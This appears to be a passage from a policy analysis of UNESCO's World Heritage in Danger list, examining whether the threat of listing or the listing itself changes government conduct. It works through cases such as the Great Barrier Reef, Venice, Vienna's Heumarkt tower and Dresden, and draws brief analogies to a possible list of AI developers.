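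These differences distort the comparison in both directions. War damages sites whether or not they are listed, so a list with many war zones makes listing look ineffective. Governments that request a listing are often willing to repair the site anyway, which makes listing look effective. When a government makes real concessions to avoid a listing, the improvement counts in favour of the unlisted group, even though the threat of listing may have caused it. When a government avoids a listing by lobbying and carries on building, the unlisted group looks worse. Nobody knows how large each distortion is, so a simple comparison could overstate or understate the effect of listing.

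Researchers could partly correct for this by adjusting statistically for the type of threat and the country's wealth, which are both on record. But they have no good measure of how willing a government was to act before the Committee took an interest, or of what its diplomats offered in private.

A better test would compare the sites the Committee listed with those that experts proposed but the Committee did not list, counting only listed sites that the experts had also proposed. The experts would at least have judged the two groups to be in comparable trouble. But the Committee often decides not to list a site because the government has just promised something, and the promise may itself affect what happens next. The published studies of the Committee's decisions described here do not attempt this test, and there may be too few cases for it.

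An AI list would be as hard to evaluate as the Danger List if developers could negotiate their way off it before publication. The most useful evidence about the Danger List comes from the histories of individual sites, where the order of events can help show whether a government changed its plans because of the Committee or for its own reasons.

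## What governments do when a listing is threatened

Governments often have a year or more between the first warning of a danger listing and the vote, which they can spend repairing the site, lobbying other governments, or both. *Political dynamics and governance of World Heritage ecosystems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2020) tried to classify these responses. It is also the source of the count of 41 threatened sites that have never been on the Danger List.

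### Five kinds of response

The researchers started with 238 natural and mixed sites and dropped 90, mostly because they were too new or too thinly documented. For the other 148, they read 3,099 documents from 1972 to 2019, including 1,390 state-of-conservation reports and 210 mission reports, and coded how each government had dealt with UNESCO. Two coders cross-checked part of the material. The researchers also checked the results against 32 confidential interviews with people including officials, advisers, campaigners and industry representatives.

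| Response | What the government does | Example | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Reports regularly and follows the Convention's norms; nobody has proposed a listing | Ilulissat Icefjord, Greenland | 83 |
| Negotiation | Has had the site listed at least once and works with UNESCO on a plan, usually with outside help | Galápagos Islands, Ecuador | 25 |
| Appropriation | Asks for a listing, or for its removal, to serve a domestic purpose | Everglades, United States | 2 |
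| Rhetorical adoption | Fends off repeated proposals with partial compliance and symbolic commitments | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | 31 |
| Passive resistance | Does little about a serious threat that UNESCO also pays little attention to | Henderson Island, a British territory in the Pacific | 7 |

Compliance is the most common response, at 56% of sites, but we can learn very little about the Danger List from those 83 sites. Denmark, for instance, adopted a management plan for Ilulissat in 2018 that deals with the effect of climate change on the site's glacier. Nobody had threatened to list the site, so the plan can't be credited to the threat of listing.

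Excluding the complying sites leaves 65. Of these, 48% were cases of rhetorical adoption, 38% negotiation, 11% passive resistance and 3% appropriation. So where a listing was at issue, governments were more likely to make a show of complying than to accept the listing and work through it.

The Everglades are the most unusual case because the US government has both sought and opposed the listing. The Clinton administration asked for it in 1993 and the Obama administration asked again in 2010, both times to gain leverage over other federal agencies, lower levels of government and private companies. In 2007, the Bush administration asked the Committee to take the site off the list, against expert advice. The listing meant much the same thing throughout, but its usefulness to the federal government depended on who was in office.

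These categories have a serious limitation as evidence about threats, because they have no obvious place for the clearest possible success. In that case, the experts propose a listing, the government fixes the problem properly, and the Committee drops the matter. The site can't count as compliance, because the experts proposed a listing, or as negotiation, because the Committee never listed it. Rhetorical adoption doesn't fit either, because it requires the government's efforts to be partial or symbolic. The 48% may therefore include some governments that did more than the label implies.

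### Why some governments resist

About 23% of the sites where governments responded with rhetorical adoption are in advanced economies and 45% are in emerging ones such as China and Russia, so poverty doesn't explain this response. By contrast, 84% of the sites where governments negotiated are in developing economies, where the technical and financial help that comes with a listing is worth more.

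Morrison and colleagues attribute the difference to natural resources. They argue that governments prefer rhetoric to compliance when their countries depend on a few valuable resource industries, however rich the country is. Their data support this less firmly than they suggest, because negotiating countries also depend heavily on natural resources. Dependence alone therefore can't separate the two groups, though dependence combined with wealth might. Their measure of dependence also adds tourism receipts to exports of fuel, metals and agricultural materials, although a dive operator and a coal exporter would want a government to treat a coral reef quite differently.

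The proposed mechanism is lobbying. According to the interviewees, coalitions of companies tell governments, UNESCO and Committee members that a listing would hurt a country's reputation, discourage foreign investment and cost jobs. Ministers and senior officials come to see the listing as a danger to their own careers, and put more effort into preventing it, through diplomacy and partial measures, than into repairing the site. One interviewee thought the list was losing its usefulness for this reason.

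Only a handful of the 32 interviews support this account, and some of its main steps rest on a single interview. Lobbying of this kind is hard to document because those involved have good reason to hide it. Still, the account is plausible, and it suggests that too much shame can be counterproductive. While a government that doesn't care about a listing will ignore it, one that cares a great deal may find it easier to fight the listing than to remove the cause.

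### The Great Barrier Reef

Australia has faced a possible listing of the Great Barrier Reef, on and off, since 2012. In 2011 the Committee expressed extreme concern that Australia had approved gas-processing plants and port works on Curtis Island, inside the World Heritage site. It asked for a mission, which visited in March 2012. That June the Committee warned that it might list the reef unless Australia made substantial progress.

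At first the warning seemed to change little. In December 2013 the federal environment minister approved dredging for a larger coal port at Abbot Point. In January 2014 the marine park authority issued a permit to dump up to three million cubic metres of the dredged material inside the park.

In May 2014 Deutsche Bank said it would not consider financing the expansion, because its policy on World Heritage sites required the government and UNESCO to agree, and they disagreed about the project's effect on the reef. Other international banks also ruled out lending, but campaigners were pressing them and coal prices were falling, so the Committee deserves only part of the credit. Still, Deutsche Bank's stated reason is unusually direct evidence that the dispute had a material consequence beyond bad publicity. The reef was not on the Danger List at the time, but under the bank's policy an open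 disagreement with UNESCO was enough to rule out financing.

Late in 2014 the federal government announced a ban on dumping material from new dredging projects in the marine park. In March 2015 the federal and Queensland governments published the Reef 2050 plan, a long-term programme for the reef. (Morrison and colleagues date the plan to 2016, but the Committee already had it when it met in 2015.) That July the Committee decided not to list the reef.

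Morrison and colleagues treat what followed as their main example of rhetorical adoption. In 2018 the government gave A$443 million for reef work to a small private foundation. An official audit and a Senate inquiry found that the award was neither competitive nor transparent, and that the foundation had limited capacity to do the work. The way the government spent the money put the plan's results at risk.

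Mass bleaching, in which overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, struck the Great Barrier Reef in 2016, 2017 and 2020. In June 2021 UNESCO published a draft decision to list the reef as in danger, citing climate change and poor water quality. Australia's environment minister flew to Europe to lobby Committee members, and the government took a group of ambassadors snorkelling on the reef. The Committee, on which Australia had a seat, put off the decision and asked for another mission to the reef.

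Australia's next report was due on 1 February 2022. A few days earlier, the government promised A$1 billion for the reef over nine years. The mission came in March and still recommended a listing. By the time UNESCO published that recommendation in November, Australia had a new government. That government later promised action on fishing and emissions, and the experts stopped proposing a listing.

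In a later draft decision, apparently from 2024, UNESCO found that the Great Barrier Reef remained "under serious threat" and that high levels of land clearing were incompatible with Australia's aims for water quality, according to The Nightly's *UNESCO urges Australia to ramp up climate change targets*. In July 2025 the World Heritage Committee asked for a full report by February 2026 and left open a listing that year, according to the Australian Museum's *Report critical test of Great Barrier Reef's health*. Australia submitted its report on 1 February 2026, according to InDaily Queensland's *Warning as Great Barrier Reef avoids ‘in danger’ listing* (2026).

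On 24 July 2026 the Committee again decided against listing the Great Barrier Reef. According to the Reef Authority, which manages the marine park, the Committee commended Australia's efforts and asked for a progress report on water quality by 1 December 2028 and a full report a year later. The Australian Marine Conservation Society counts this as the fifth request in a row for Australia to report back, in *World Heritage Committee keeps Great Barrier Reef in its sights* (2026). *Great Barrier Reef again avoids 'in danger' label* (Vaid Dhulia, 2026) quotes Australia's assistant tourism minister, Nita Green, welcoming the longer gap between reports.

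### What the threat changed in Australia

Australian governments had strong domestic reasons to protect the Great Barrier Reef. The government estimates that the reef brings in about A$9 billion a year and supports some 77,000 jobs. Australian voters care about it, and campaigners would have fought over Abbot Point even without the World Heritage Committee's involvement. So the fact that a measure followed a warning doesn't prove that the warning caused it.

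The Queensland Government's *UNESCO draft decision recognises progress protecting the Great Barrier Reef* (2026) points out that the draft came shortly after the state had announced a record A$330.5 million for reef health. Queensland normally presents its budget in June and the Committee meets in the summer, so in most years any reef money in the budget will appear just before the Committee's decision. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the threat of listing prompted the funding.

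The threat of listing is more likely to have influenced the Reef 2050 plan. The Committee had asked for a long-term plan, and the two governments delivered one a few months before the vote that could have led to a listing. There had been earlier reef programmes, so some programme would have existed anyway, but probably not this plan on this timetable.

The dumping ban is harder to attribute. It addressed one of UNESCO's main concerns, and the government that announced it had approved the dumping less than a year before, which suggests that outside pressure changed its decision. But that pressure came from scientists, tourism businesses, banks and a large public campaign as well as from the Committee. A state election was also approaching, and Labor won it in January 2015 after promising to protect the reef. The threat of listing was probably one cause among several, and it gave the other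 groups pressing the government a date to work towards.

The government promised the A$1 billion in January 2022, within days of a UNESCO deadline and four months before a federal election in which Queensland's reef towns mattered. The deadline may well explain the timing, but it doesn't explain the amount.

The link is clearer for fishing. The 2022 mission criticised the use of gill nets, which also catch dugongs, turtles and dolphins, and in 2023 the new government promised to remove the nets from the reef. The Committee is still holding the government to that promise, and in 2026 it asked for the nets to be gone by the middle of 2027, according to WWF-Australia's *UNESCO says Australia must do more to protect the Reef* (2026).

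The Committee has had much less influence on Australia's emissions policy. Labor won the 2022 election on a promise of deeper emissions cuts. The Australian Marine Conservation Society acknowledges the higher targets but says the government is still approving new coal mines and gas drilling.

The threat has achieved least on water pollution. The society says Australia has never met the reef-wide targets it set in 2009, despite extending the deadline three times. At the current rate, it would not reach the nitrogen target until the next century. The society is an advocacy group, but the Committee also singled out water quality as an area needing faster progress.

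These results differ because some measures are easier for a government to take than others. A minister can ban dumping or buy out a net fishery with one decision, and only a few businesses lose by it. Cleaner rivers depend on what thousands of farmers and landowners do every year across a huge area, and those people vote. A threat that comes up once a year seems to be enough to secure the first kind of measure but not the second.

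The reef has still bleached six times since 2016. Australia could not have stopped the ocean from warming even if it had done everything the Committee asked, so the reef's condition is a poor measure of whether the threat of listing changed Australia's conduct.

Morrison and colleagues go further, arguing that keeping the reef off the list did harm by making damaging developments easier to approve and helping the government justify weaker climate commitments. If they are right, each successful defence gave the government a decision it could cite as proof of good conduct. Ministers certainly use the decisions this way, as both the Queensland and federal governments did in July 2026. Whether a listing would have blocked any particular project is much less certain.

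### Venice

Venice is the best example of a threatened listing that produced a specific measure. In June 2021 the experts proposed a danger listing, partly because of the cruise ships that sailed past St Mark's Square. On 13 July, three days before the Committee's session opened, the Italian government banned ships over 25,000 tonnes from the basin in front of the square and from the Giudecca canal, starting on 1 August. The culture minister, Dario Franceschini, publicly linked the ban to the risk of a listing. The Committee then left Venice off the list.

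Venetians had protested against the ships for years before UNESCO's threat. Italy had adopted limits in 2012, after the Costa Concordia disaster, but never put them into full effect because the ships had no other route to the port. In 2019 a cruise ship crashed into a tourist boat and a wharf in the city, and the pandemic then stopped most cruises, which made a ban easier to introduce. A ban would quite possibly have come without the threat, but the threat most plausibly explains why it came that week, after nine years of delay.

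The measure also still allowed large ships to enter the lagoon by another channel and dock at the industrial port of Marghera. In 2023 UNESCO's experts again proposed listing the city, this time over mass tourism, building projects and climate change. On 12 September the city council approved a €5 charge for day visitors on busy days. Two days later the Committee again declined to list the city.

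The fee had been under discussion since before the pandemic, so its timing, like that of the cruise ban, looks like a response to the vote. But a €5 charge is unlikely to put off many people who have already paid to travel to Venice. Italy announced a measure within days of each decision, and the Committee accepted it both times, so a government that learns from this will keep a measure in reserve for the next session.

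### The Koblenz cable car

The cable car at Koblenz, in western Germany, is an example of a different kind of pressure, a demand with a distant deadline. It crosses the Rhine from the city centre to the fortress of Ehrenbreitstein, inside the Upper Middle Rhine Valley World Heritage site. The operator built it as a temporary attraction for a 2011 national garden show, according to *Cable Car Stations Koblenz*, a project page by Snøhetta, the architects who later redesigned its stations.

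In June 2013 the Committee decided that the cable car had to be removed by 30 June 2026. Europa Nostra, a federation of European heritage groups, welcomed the decision. The decision also let a temporary structure run for another thirteen years. Germany had reason to take the demand seriously because it had lost Dresden's World Heritage title over a bridge four years earlier.

The city and the state of Rhineland-Palatinate used the time to make the cable car permanent. By 2023 the Committee was no longer simply insisting on demolition. It asked them to examine the valley station's location, make the station's design as neutral as possible, and keep UNESCO informed, according to Snow Industry News' *Koblenz Cable Car Gets UNESCO Thumbs Up*, which relies on statements from the state and the city. The state was pleased with the decision but refused to reexamine the location, saying it had compared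 nine options before choosing the site and saw no reason to discuss the matter again.

It was more willing to compromise on design. The city held a competition, which Snøhetta won with stations meant to fit in with the historic surroundings. They will also be wider and higher than the present ones for easier maintenance, and will cost €10 million to €12 million, according to SI Magazin, a trade magazine for the ski and cable car industry. The magazine expected building to start in the winter of 2026/27 if UNESCO approved the design. The cable car's permit ran out at the end of 2025, and without a renewal the operator would have had to dismantle it by the middle of 2026.

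The Koblenz cable car is still there after its deadline passed. On 7 October 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wie geht es jetzt mit der Seilbahn weiter, Herr Nigsch?* (2026) introduced an interview with the cable car's managing director about the planned rebuilding. The operator had already cut the price of annual passes for 2027, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Koblenzer Seilbahn bietet Dauerkarten viel günstiger an* (2026) reported. Three days later, the same newspaper asked whether commuters could use the cable car too. The operator's website, Seilbahn Koblenz's *Koblenz cable car*, announced a short break in November, with services resuming on the 19th.

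The Committee met less than three weeks after its deadline and did not put the Rhine valley on the Danger List. Koblenz kept its cable car in the same place, with larger stations and a more careful design. The Committee influenced that design, but this was a minor result compared with what it had demanded in 2013.

One defence of this outcome is that the cable car is popular, wheelchair users can ride it, and it spares the valley some car traffic. The Committee may have concluded that demolition was out of proportion to the harm. But it had set the date so far ahead that people had time to get used to the cable car, and by 2026 demolition would have meant removing part of the city's transport. An AI developer could gain the same advantage much faster, since a few months may be enough for customers to build a new model into their work.

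### Whether the threat works better than the listing

Many people who work with the Danger List believe that the threat of a listing achieves more than the listing itself, and there are good reasons to expect this. A government that acts before the vote can avoid the embarrassment altogether, while one that acts afterwards can gain only removal from the list, perhaps years later. Plans are also easier to change than buildings, and warnings tend to come while at least some of the damage is still only planned.

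Venice in 2021 and the Great Barrier Reef in 2014 and 2015 both fit this pattern well. In each case, a government that had tolerated a harmful practice for years ended it shortly before a vote.

The threat of a listing does not always deter governments. Australia approved the Abbot Point dredging while already under threat of a listing. Suriname carried on with its assembly hall in Paramaribo through years of UNESCO recommendations. In Russia, the State Duma changed the law protecting Lake Baikal to allow construction and clear-cut logging along the shore. The World Heritage Centre responded by proposing to list the lake, according to Rivers without Boundaries, a campaign group. Baikal was not among the six sites that the Committee added in July 2026.

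Apart from those listed because of war or at their government's request, the sites that reach the list are mostly ones where a warning has already failed. Listing would therefore look less effective than a threat even if the two worked equally well, so counting the successes of each would not show which works better.

There is also an opposite bias, because the public record probably misses many of the quickest successes, though nobody knows how many. A government that responds to the first letter from the World Heritage Centre may never appear in a draft decision, and Morrison and colleagues would count it as complying or not notice it at all.

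The threat of listing can speed up a specific measure when the government can order it alone, few people lose by it, and the vote is close. It has done much less for problems that need years of costly work, such as farm pollution or mass tourism, and it did not get the cable car in Koblenz taken down. It also rewards measures that a government can announce, whether or not they address the cause.

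Governments will take a threat of listing seriously only if the Committee sometimes carries it out. It listed Paramaribo, but Suriname is a small country with few means of lobbying. Australia has far more, and it avoided a listing in 2015, 2021 and 2026. Its diplomats have little reason to expect a different result when the next full report is due in December 2029.

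## What changes after a site is listed or deleted

When a site goes on the Danger List, its government gets written conditions for taking it off: a "desired state of conservation" and the corrective measures for reaching it. The government often drafts these conditions itself.

### The conditions for leaving

Bundeskanzleramt's *Desired State of Conservation for Removal of the Property from the List* sets out the conditions for taking Vienna off the list. The Austrian authorities drew it up in consultation with the World Heritage Centre and ICOMOS. Each entry gives an indicator of success, the reason for it, a way to verify it, its current status and a target date. For example, the city was to have a new management plan in force by July 2021 and then show through five years of monitoring that the plan worked.

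The conditions were strictest for the Heumarkt building project, which had led to the listing. Austria had already commissioned one study of the project's effects, the *Heritage Impact Assessment* by michael kloos planning and heritage consultancy. An independent expert now had to assess a revised design by the same method and conclude that it did not harm the site's Outstanding Universal Value, and ICOMOS then had to agree. Because the method was fixed in advance, Austria could not switch to a more lenient one if the second result was also bad.

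At its yearly review, the Committee can ask for further measures, take the site off the list or start considering whether to delete it. The review can be brief. In July 2025 the Committee kept Vienna on the list without any discussion, according to VOL.AT's *UNESCO Meeting*. The Committee can also take off a site that has not met the conditions for leaving the list.

### How much money comes with a listing

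The World Heritage Fund is small. Article 16 of the Convention caps each state's compulsory contribution at 1% of what it pays towards UNESCO's regular budget, which brings in a few million dollars a year for more than 1,200 sites. An emergency grant of $75,000 can pay for a survey or urgent repairs, but not for restoring a town or policing a national park.

Even the Committee's larger programmes have modest budgets. Its strategy for small island states, adopted in July 2026, has a budget of $13 million up to 2034, according to ArtDependence. That is about $1.5 million a year for dozens of countries.

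Bigger sums come from outside donors, and a listing can help a government attract them. Ecuador received repeated technical and financial help for the Galápagos Islands, which were on the list from 2007 to 2010, according to Morrison and colleagues. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the United Nations Foundation, a charity, supported rangers in the listed parks from 2000. It is hard to know how much of this money would have come without the listings, since the Galápagos and Congo's gorillas attract donors anyway.

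### How long sites stay on the list

Of the 91 listings recorded up to July 2017, 37 had ended by then and 54 were still in force. Over the next nine years, the World Heritage Committee added 15 sites to the Danger List, judged ten to be out of danger and deleted Liverpool from the World Heritage List. In total, 47 listings have ended in recovery, at least officially, and 58 are still in force.

Some recoveries did not last. Five sites have been on the list twice, and four of those are on it now: the Everglades, Garamba in the Congo, Timbuktu in Mali and the Río Plátano reserve in Honduras.

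Sites that have left the list typically spent about nine years on it. Cologne Cathedral left after two years, and Abu Mena, an early Christian site in Egypt with a groundwater problem, left after 24. Half of the 58 current sites joined in 2013 or earlier, and 15 have been listed for at least 20 years, including the Old City of Jerusalem, which joined in 1982.

UNESCO has described the list as an emergency measure of limited duration, but in practice sites often stay on it for a long time. War accounts for many of the long stays, and corrective measures will not end a war. But a long listing must lose much of its force as a reputational sanction, because a site that has been listed for years is no longer news.

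### Vienna, from 73 metres to 49.95

*Heritage Impact Assessment 2plus* (Kloos, Tirai and Tebart, 2023) lists ten sessions before 2017 at which the Committee had Vienna's historic centre on its agenda. The Committee then put the site on the Danger List, mainly because the city's planning rules did not protect the historic centre well enough and because of the Heumarkt project, the most prominent result of those rules.

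Michael Tojner, a private investor, wanted to replace the InterContinental hotel, beside an ice rink and a concert hall, and add a tower of flats. The tower would have intruded on the famous view over the city from the Upper Belvedere palace gardens. UNESCO wanted nothing in the area higher than 43 metres.

| Date | Height of the residential building | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 73 m, or 75 m in some reports | |
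| 2016 | 66.3 m | Redesign after protests, before the listing |
| July 2017 | 66.3 m | The Committee lists Vienna |
| Spring 2021 | 56.5 m | Talks led by the foreign ministry; a slab replaces the tower |
| September 2023 | 49.95 m | Two more floors removed around the time of the Committee's session |
| July 2026 | 49.95 m | The Committee takes Vienna off the list |

The listing cannot have caused the first cut to the tower, although the threat of listing may have contributed. The Independent reported at the time of the listing that the tower had already lost three storeys, and Artdaily's *Vienna historic centre added to UNESCO 'in danger' list* attributes the cut to protests. The redesign also did not make the project smaller overall. In vai's *Heumarkt Deklaration* (2020), opponents of the project say that its total volume grew by about 25% in 2016.

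The second cut came out of talks that began in March 2021 between the city, the investor, his architects and two federal ministries. They considered six designs to find one that the Committee and ICOMOS could accept. The new assessment found that the chosen design would do "large" harm, one grade below the earlier "severe", and the assessors called it a compromise and not a solution.

The third cut is the easiest to credit to the Committee. In June 2023 the published plans still had a height of 56.5 metres, according to Vindobona's *Historic Center of Vienna Remains on the UNESCO Red List*. The experts then proposed keeping Vienna on the list because the building was too big, and by the September session two more floors had been cut from the plans. The Committee still kept Vienna on the list and asked for a significantly smaller scheme and an assessment of the new version.

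Kloos and colleagues carried out that assessment for the Austrian government. They found that the harm to the view from the Upper Belvedere was still large, and that reducing it to a moderate level would mean taking two more storeys off both buildings. The residential building would then be about 44 metres high, close to the limit UNESCO had wanted from the start.

Austria lobbied instead of lowering the building again. Schwarz (2026), in *UNESCO-Welterbe*, describes how the city and the federal government gave up trying to convince the World Heritage Centre and ICOMOS and went directly to the ambassadors of the 21 states on the Committee. Peter Brezovszky, a retired diplomat who had led the 2021 talks for the foreign ministry, spent months on the campaign. Vienna received ambassadors for a fact-finding visit in May. Because everyone expected ICOMOS to recommend keeping the site on the list,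 Austria wrote its own draft decision, which a state secretary presented in Paris with a promotional video.

On 27 July 2026, after a long debate, the Committee took Vienna off the list against ICOMOS's advice and accepted the 49.95-metre version as compatible with World Heritage status. According to Mayr and Schwarz (2026) in *Weltkulturerbe*, Ukraine was Austria's main advocate at the meeting. Qatar News Agency's *With Qatari Participation, UNESCO World Heritage Committee Inscribes 25 New Sites* reports that delegates voted on the removal, but the city's heritage envoy said the decision was unanimous.

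The Committee had kept Vienna on the list in 2025 with the same design under consideration, so the last change before the site's removal was diplomatic. The project had failed Austria's own written conditions, because the independent assessment still found harm.

The record on planning rules is better, though incomplete. The city council adopted a management plan and tighter planning rules in November 2021 and amended the rules two years later. In APA-OTS's *Bürgermeister Ludwig erfreut über UNESCO-Weltkulturerbe-Entscheidung* (2026), Vienna's mayor credits the removal to several measures, including changes in the building code, a register of historic roofs and a new policy on high-rises. He also cites an extension of the underground railway, which has little to do with the reasons for the listing.

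A question published by Stadt Wien, Vienna's city administration, quotes a 2025 report in which Austria promised UNESCO that the historic centre would again be closed to high-rises. The questioner says the city withdrew the promise a month later and that the 2026 report left the policy out.

Grüne Wien (2026), the city's Green party, welcomed the removal but said that the city still had to put the roof register into effect and prove that the management plan had worked over the past five years. The plan would not be five years old until November 2026, four months after the Committee took the site off the list.

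About 16 of the 23 metres were cut after the listing, and a project that was due to start in 2019 had not started by July 2026. Residents, opposition parties and the courts were also working against the project, so these results can't all be attributed to the listing. The listing also put pressure on the wrong party to some extent, because Austria had signed the Convention but the investor controlled the design. The mayor, quoted in VOL.AT's *World Heritage Status*, said it was up to the investor's company to present a project that could be built.

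The most tangible obstacle was a court ruling that the project needed an environmental impact assessment. The Vienna provincial government had decided in November 2024 that no assessment was needed, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned this, mainly because the building might damage the city's World Heritage status, according to Vindobona's *Heumarkt Project and UNESCO*. Tojner's lawyer objected that the courts were handing a legal judgement to UNESCO. A higher court dismissed the appeal a few days before the Committee's decision, so the assessment must still go ahead, although Mayr and Schwarz think the project is now much more likely to pass. The city's conservative opposition party, ÖVP Wien (2026), pointed to the pending assessment and said the removal was no blank cheque.

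National law thus gave a reputational system a material consequence. But the court relied on Vienna's World Heritage status, which the city would have had without the danger listing.

### Four other listings

Vienna's outcome was mixed. Some other listings ended with a clearer change of conduct, and some with hardly any.

| Site | On the list | Main threat | What changed | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
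| Cologne Cathedral, Germany | 2004–2006 | Towers planned across the Rhine | The city gave up most of the towers | Local opposition |
| Belize Barrier Reef | 2009–2018 | Mangrove clearing and coastal building, later oil | Ban on offshore oil, new mangrove rules | Campaigners, a court ruling, tourism |
| Everglades, United States | 1993–2007, 2010– | Diverted and polluted water | Large restoration programme, unfinished | Federal and state law, lawsuits |
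| Virunga, DR Congo | 1994– | War, refugees, poaching | Better protection of gorillas; war continues | Armed groups, foreign donors |

#### Cologne

Cologne Cathedral is the quickest success. The city had planned a group of towers in Deutz, across the river from the cathedral, and the Committee feared they would compete with its spires on the skyline. The city had already allowed one tower of about 100 metres, which still stands, but gave up the others. The Committee removed the cathedral from the danger list after two years.

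The listing worked in unusually favourable circumstances. Most of the towers had not been built, the council could stop them by changing its own plans, and few things matter more to Cologne's image than the cathedral. Because Germany had opposed the listing, Cologne is also one of the best examples of a sanction working on an unwilling government. In Vienna, by contrast, the city supported the project, and an investor had put years of work into it.

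#### Belize

When the Committee listed the Belize Barrier Reef in 2009, its main concerns were mangrove clearing and the sale of land for development. Oil soon became part of the dispute because the government had given companies the right to explore in much of the country's waters.

In 2012 the campaign group Oceana organised an unofficial referendum in Belize, in which about 96% of nearly 30,000 voters opposed offshore drilling. In 2013 the country's Supreme Court declared the offshore contracts void. The government still allowed a seismic survey near the reef in 2016, then suspended it after an outcry. At the end of 2017 it adopted an indefinite moratorium on oil operations in all of Belize's waters, an area much larger than the World Heritage site. It also tightened its rules on mangroves, and the Committee took the reef off the list in June 2018.

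The referendum and the court case might have led to the ban without the Committee. Tourism was also a strong reason for it, since a large part of the population depends on the reef for its living. The listing most likely helped by giving the government something to gain from a permanent law. A government can sign new contracts after a court cancels the existing ones, and the Committee wanted lasting protection before it would take the site off the list.

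Belize's oil ban was more substantial than anything Italy did to keep Venice off the list. This may be partly because Belize had to meet conditions to leave the list, while Italy only had to persuade the Committee to postpone listing Venice. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Belize had almost no offshore oil industry to lose.

#### The Everglades

The United States government requested both Everglades listings, so its cooperation is little evidence of whether shame changes a government's behavior. Hurricane Andrew had damaged the park in 1992, and decades of drainage for farms and cities had reduced and polluted its water supply.

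In 2000 Congress approved a plan to restore the Everglades, initially estimated at nearly $8 billion and shared between the federal government and Florida. The cost has since risen well above $20 billion. American taxpayers provide the money, and the World Heritage Fund could never have paid for a programme this large. Florida had its own reasons to act, since the Everglades supply drinking water to millions of its residents and a federal lawsuit over water pollution began before the first listing.

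The park has now spent 30 of the past 33 years on the list. The Committee removed it at the Bush administration's request but put it back three years later because it was still deteriorating, as the experts had warned.

#### The Congolese parks

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has four parks on the list, all in the east or north-east. Virunga was added in 1994, when huge numbers of people fleeing the Rwandan genocide and its aftermath settled around the park and cut its trees for fuel. Garamba returned to the list in 1996, and Kahuzi-Biega and the Okapi reserve followed in 1997. Armed groups have controlled parts of these parks on and off ever since, and have killed many rangers.

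Listing a site does not shame the militias, and the government could not meet the Committee's conditions in places it did not control. Garamba had about 15 northern white rhinos when it was first listed in 1984. After the park received foreign help, the number roughly doubled by the 1990s, and the Committee took the park off the list in 1992. War and poaching then returned, and nobody has seen a wild northern white rhino there since about 2006.

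Some conditions in the Congolese parks improved. The number of mountain gorillas in the mountains that Virunga shares with parks in Rwanda and Uganda rose from about 480 in 2010 to just over 600 in 2016. Rangers, vets and foreign donors deserve most of the credit, and the listing at most helped bring in some of the money. A fifth Congolese park, Salonga, left the list in 2021. It lies in the centre of the country, far from the main fighting, and the government had more control there.

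The state also made choices that it can't blame on the war. In 2022 it offered oil companies exploration rights in areas that overlapped with Virunga, then cancelled the auction two years later, officially because the bids were unsatisfactory. In 2014 a British company, Soco International, had promised not to drill in Virunga unless UNESCO and the government agreed that drilling was compatible with its World Heritage status. The company, which had shareholders in London, was more sensitive to UNESCO's opinion than the government in Kinshasa was. But like Deutsche Bank in the case of the coal port near the Great Barrier Reef, it referred to World Heritage status, not to the Danger List.

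At its July 2026 session the Committee also recognised additional natural values at Garamba, according to ArtDependence, but left the park on the Danger List, so a site can evidently gain prestige while still on the list.

### The three deletions

In all three cases where the Committee deleted a site, the government or city concerned knew it could lose World Heritage status and put another goal first.

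The World Heritage Committee deleted Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary from the World Heritage List in 2007, and Oman did not contest the decision. The sanctuary had joined the list in 1994, after Oman reintroduced the oryx, a white antelope that had died out in the wild. Poachers then reduced the herd from about 450 in 1996 to 65, with only about four breeding pairs. Oman also cut the protected area by 90% so that it could look for oil and gas.

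**The Dresden Elbe Valley, 2009.** Dresden wanted a four-lane bridge across the river to relieve traffic, and about two-thirds of voters supported it in a local referendum in 2005. The Committee put the valley on the Danger List in 2006, two years after it had become a World Heritage site, and warned that it would lose that status if the bridge was built. Opponents suggested a tunnel, but the courts ruled that the city had to follow the referendum. Work began in 2007, the Committee deleted the site in 2009 and the bridge opened in 2013.

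The Committee put Liverpool's docks on the Danger List in 2012 because of Liverpool Waters, a £5.5 billion plan for offices, flats and towers on the derelict northern docks. Everton Football Club later got permission to fill in a historic dock for a new stadium. City leaders argued that the area needed jobs and investment more than an empty dock. The Committee deleted the site in 2021, and the stadium opened in 2025.

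None of the three projects stopped because of the deletion, and it is hard to find any material loss. The Committee does not fine a state for losing a site or prevent it from nominating others. Germany has added many World Heritage sites since 2009. Britain gained one in Wales a week after Liverpool lost its title, and Oman sat on the Committee that deleted Liverpool.

Dresden and Liverpool could no longer advertise the World Heritage title, but both remained popular with tourists. Neither had depended much on the title, because visitors go to Dresden for its baroque centre and to Liverpool for the Beatles and football. A remote site that few people had heard of before it gained the title would probably lose more visitors.

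Deletion also ends the Committee's influence over the site, because the Committee no longer reviews it each year and can no longer threaten to remove its title. The Committee therefore has a reason to keep a failing site on the Danger List for years, in the hope that a future government will be more cooperative.

Deletion is probably most useful as a warning to others. Within five years, Germany gave in to keep Cologne on the World Heritage List but let Dresden be deleted. The difference seems to lie in the projects, since Cologne could easily give up its remaining planned towers, whereas Dresden would have had to overrule its own voters.

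### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of a danger listing on a site's condition. The available studies either measure something similar or compare the same site before and after listing without a suitable control group.

Forest cover is the easiest outcome to measure, because satellites record it everywhere. When the Committee took the rainforests of the Atsinanana in Madagascar off the list in 2025, UNESCO reported that 63% of the lost forest cover had recovered. This is encouraging, but the figure only compares the forest before and after, and it comes from an organisation that helped run the recovery. The illegal rosewood trade, which caused much of the damage, may also have declined for reasons other than the listing.

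The Río Plátano reserve in Honduras is a less encouraging example. It lost more than 8% of its forest in the years after 2000, while it was on the list, then off it, then on it again. Researchers could compare the rate of loss in the three phases, but the result would be hard to interpret because drug traffickers and ranchers moved into the reserve during the same period and the government lost control of parts of it.

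Governments and companies often argue that a listing will drive visitors away. TJRyan Foundation's *Does tourism really suffer at sites listed as World Heritage in Danger?* summarises John Day's analysis of the Galápagos, Belize and the Everglades. Day found no sign that listing deterred tourists, and suggested that the international attention might even help a site. Three famous places are a small sample, and visitor numbers also depend on flights, exchange rates and recessions. But a large drop would have been noticeable, so his analysis is evidence against predictions of one.

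It also weakens the case for the list as a sanction. If tourists don't react to a listing, bad publicity loses one of the main ways it could cost a government money. Governments that resist a listing may be overestimating the damage, or they may care more about embarrassment than income.

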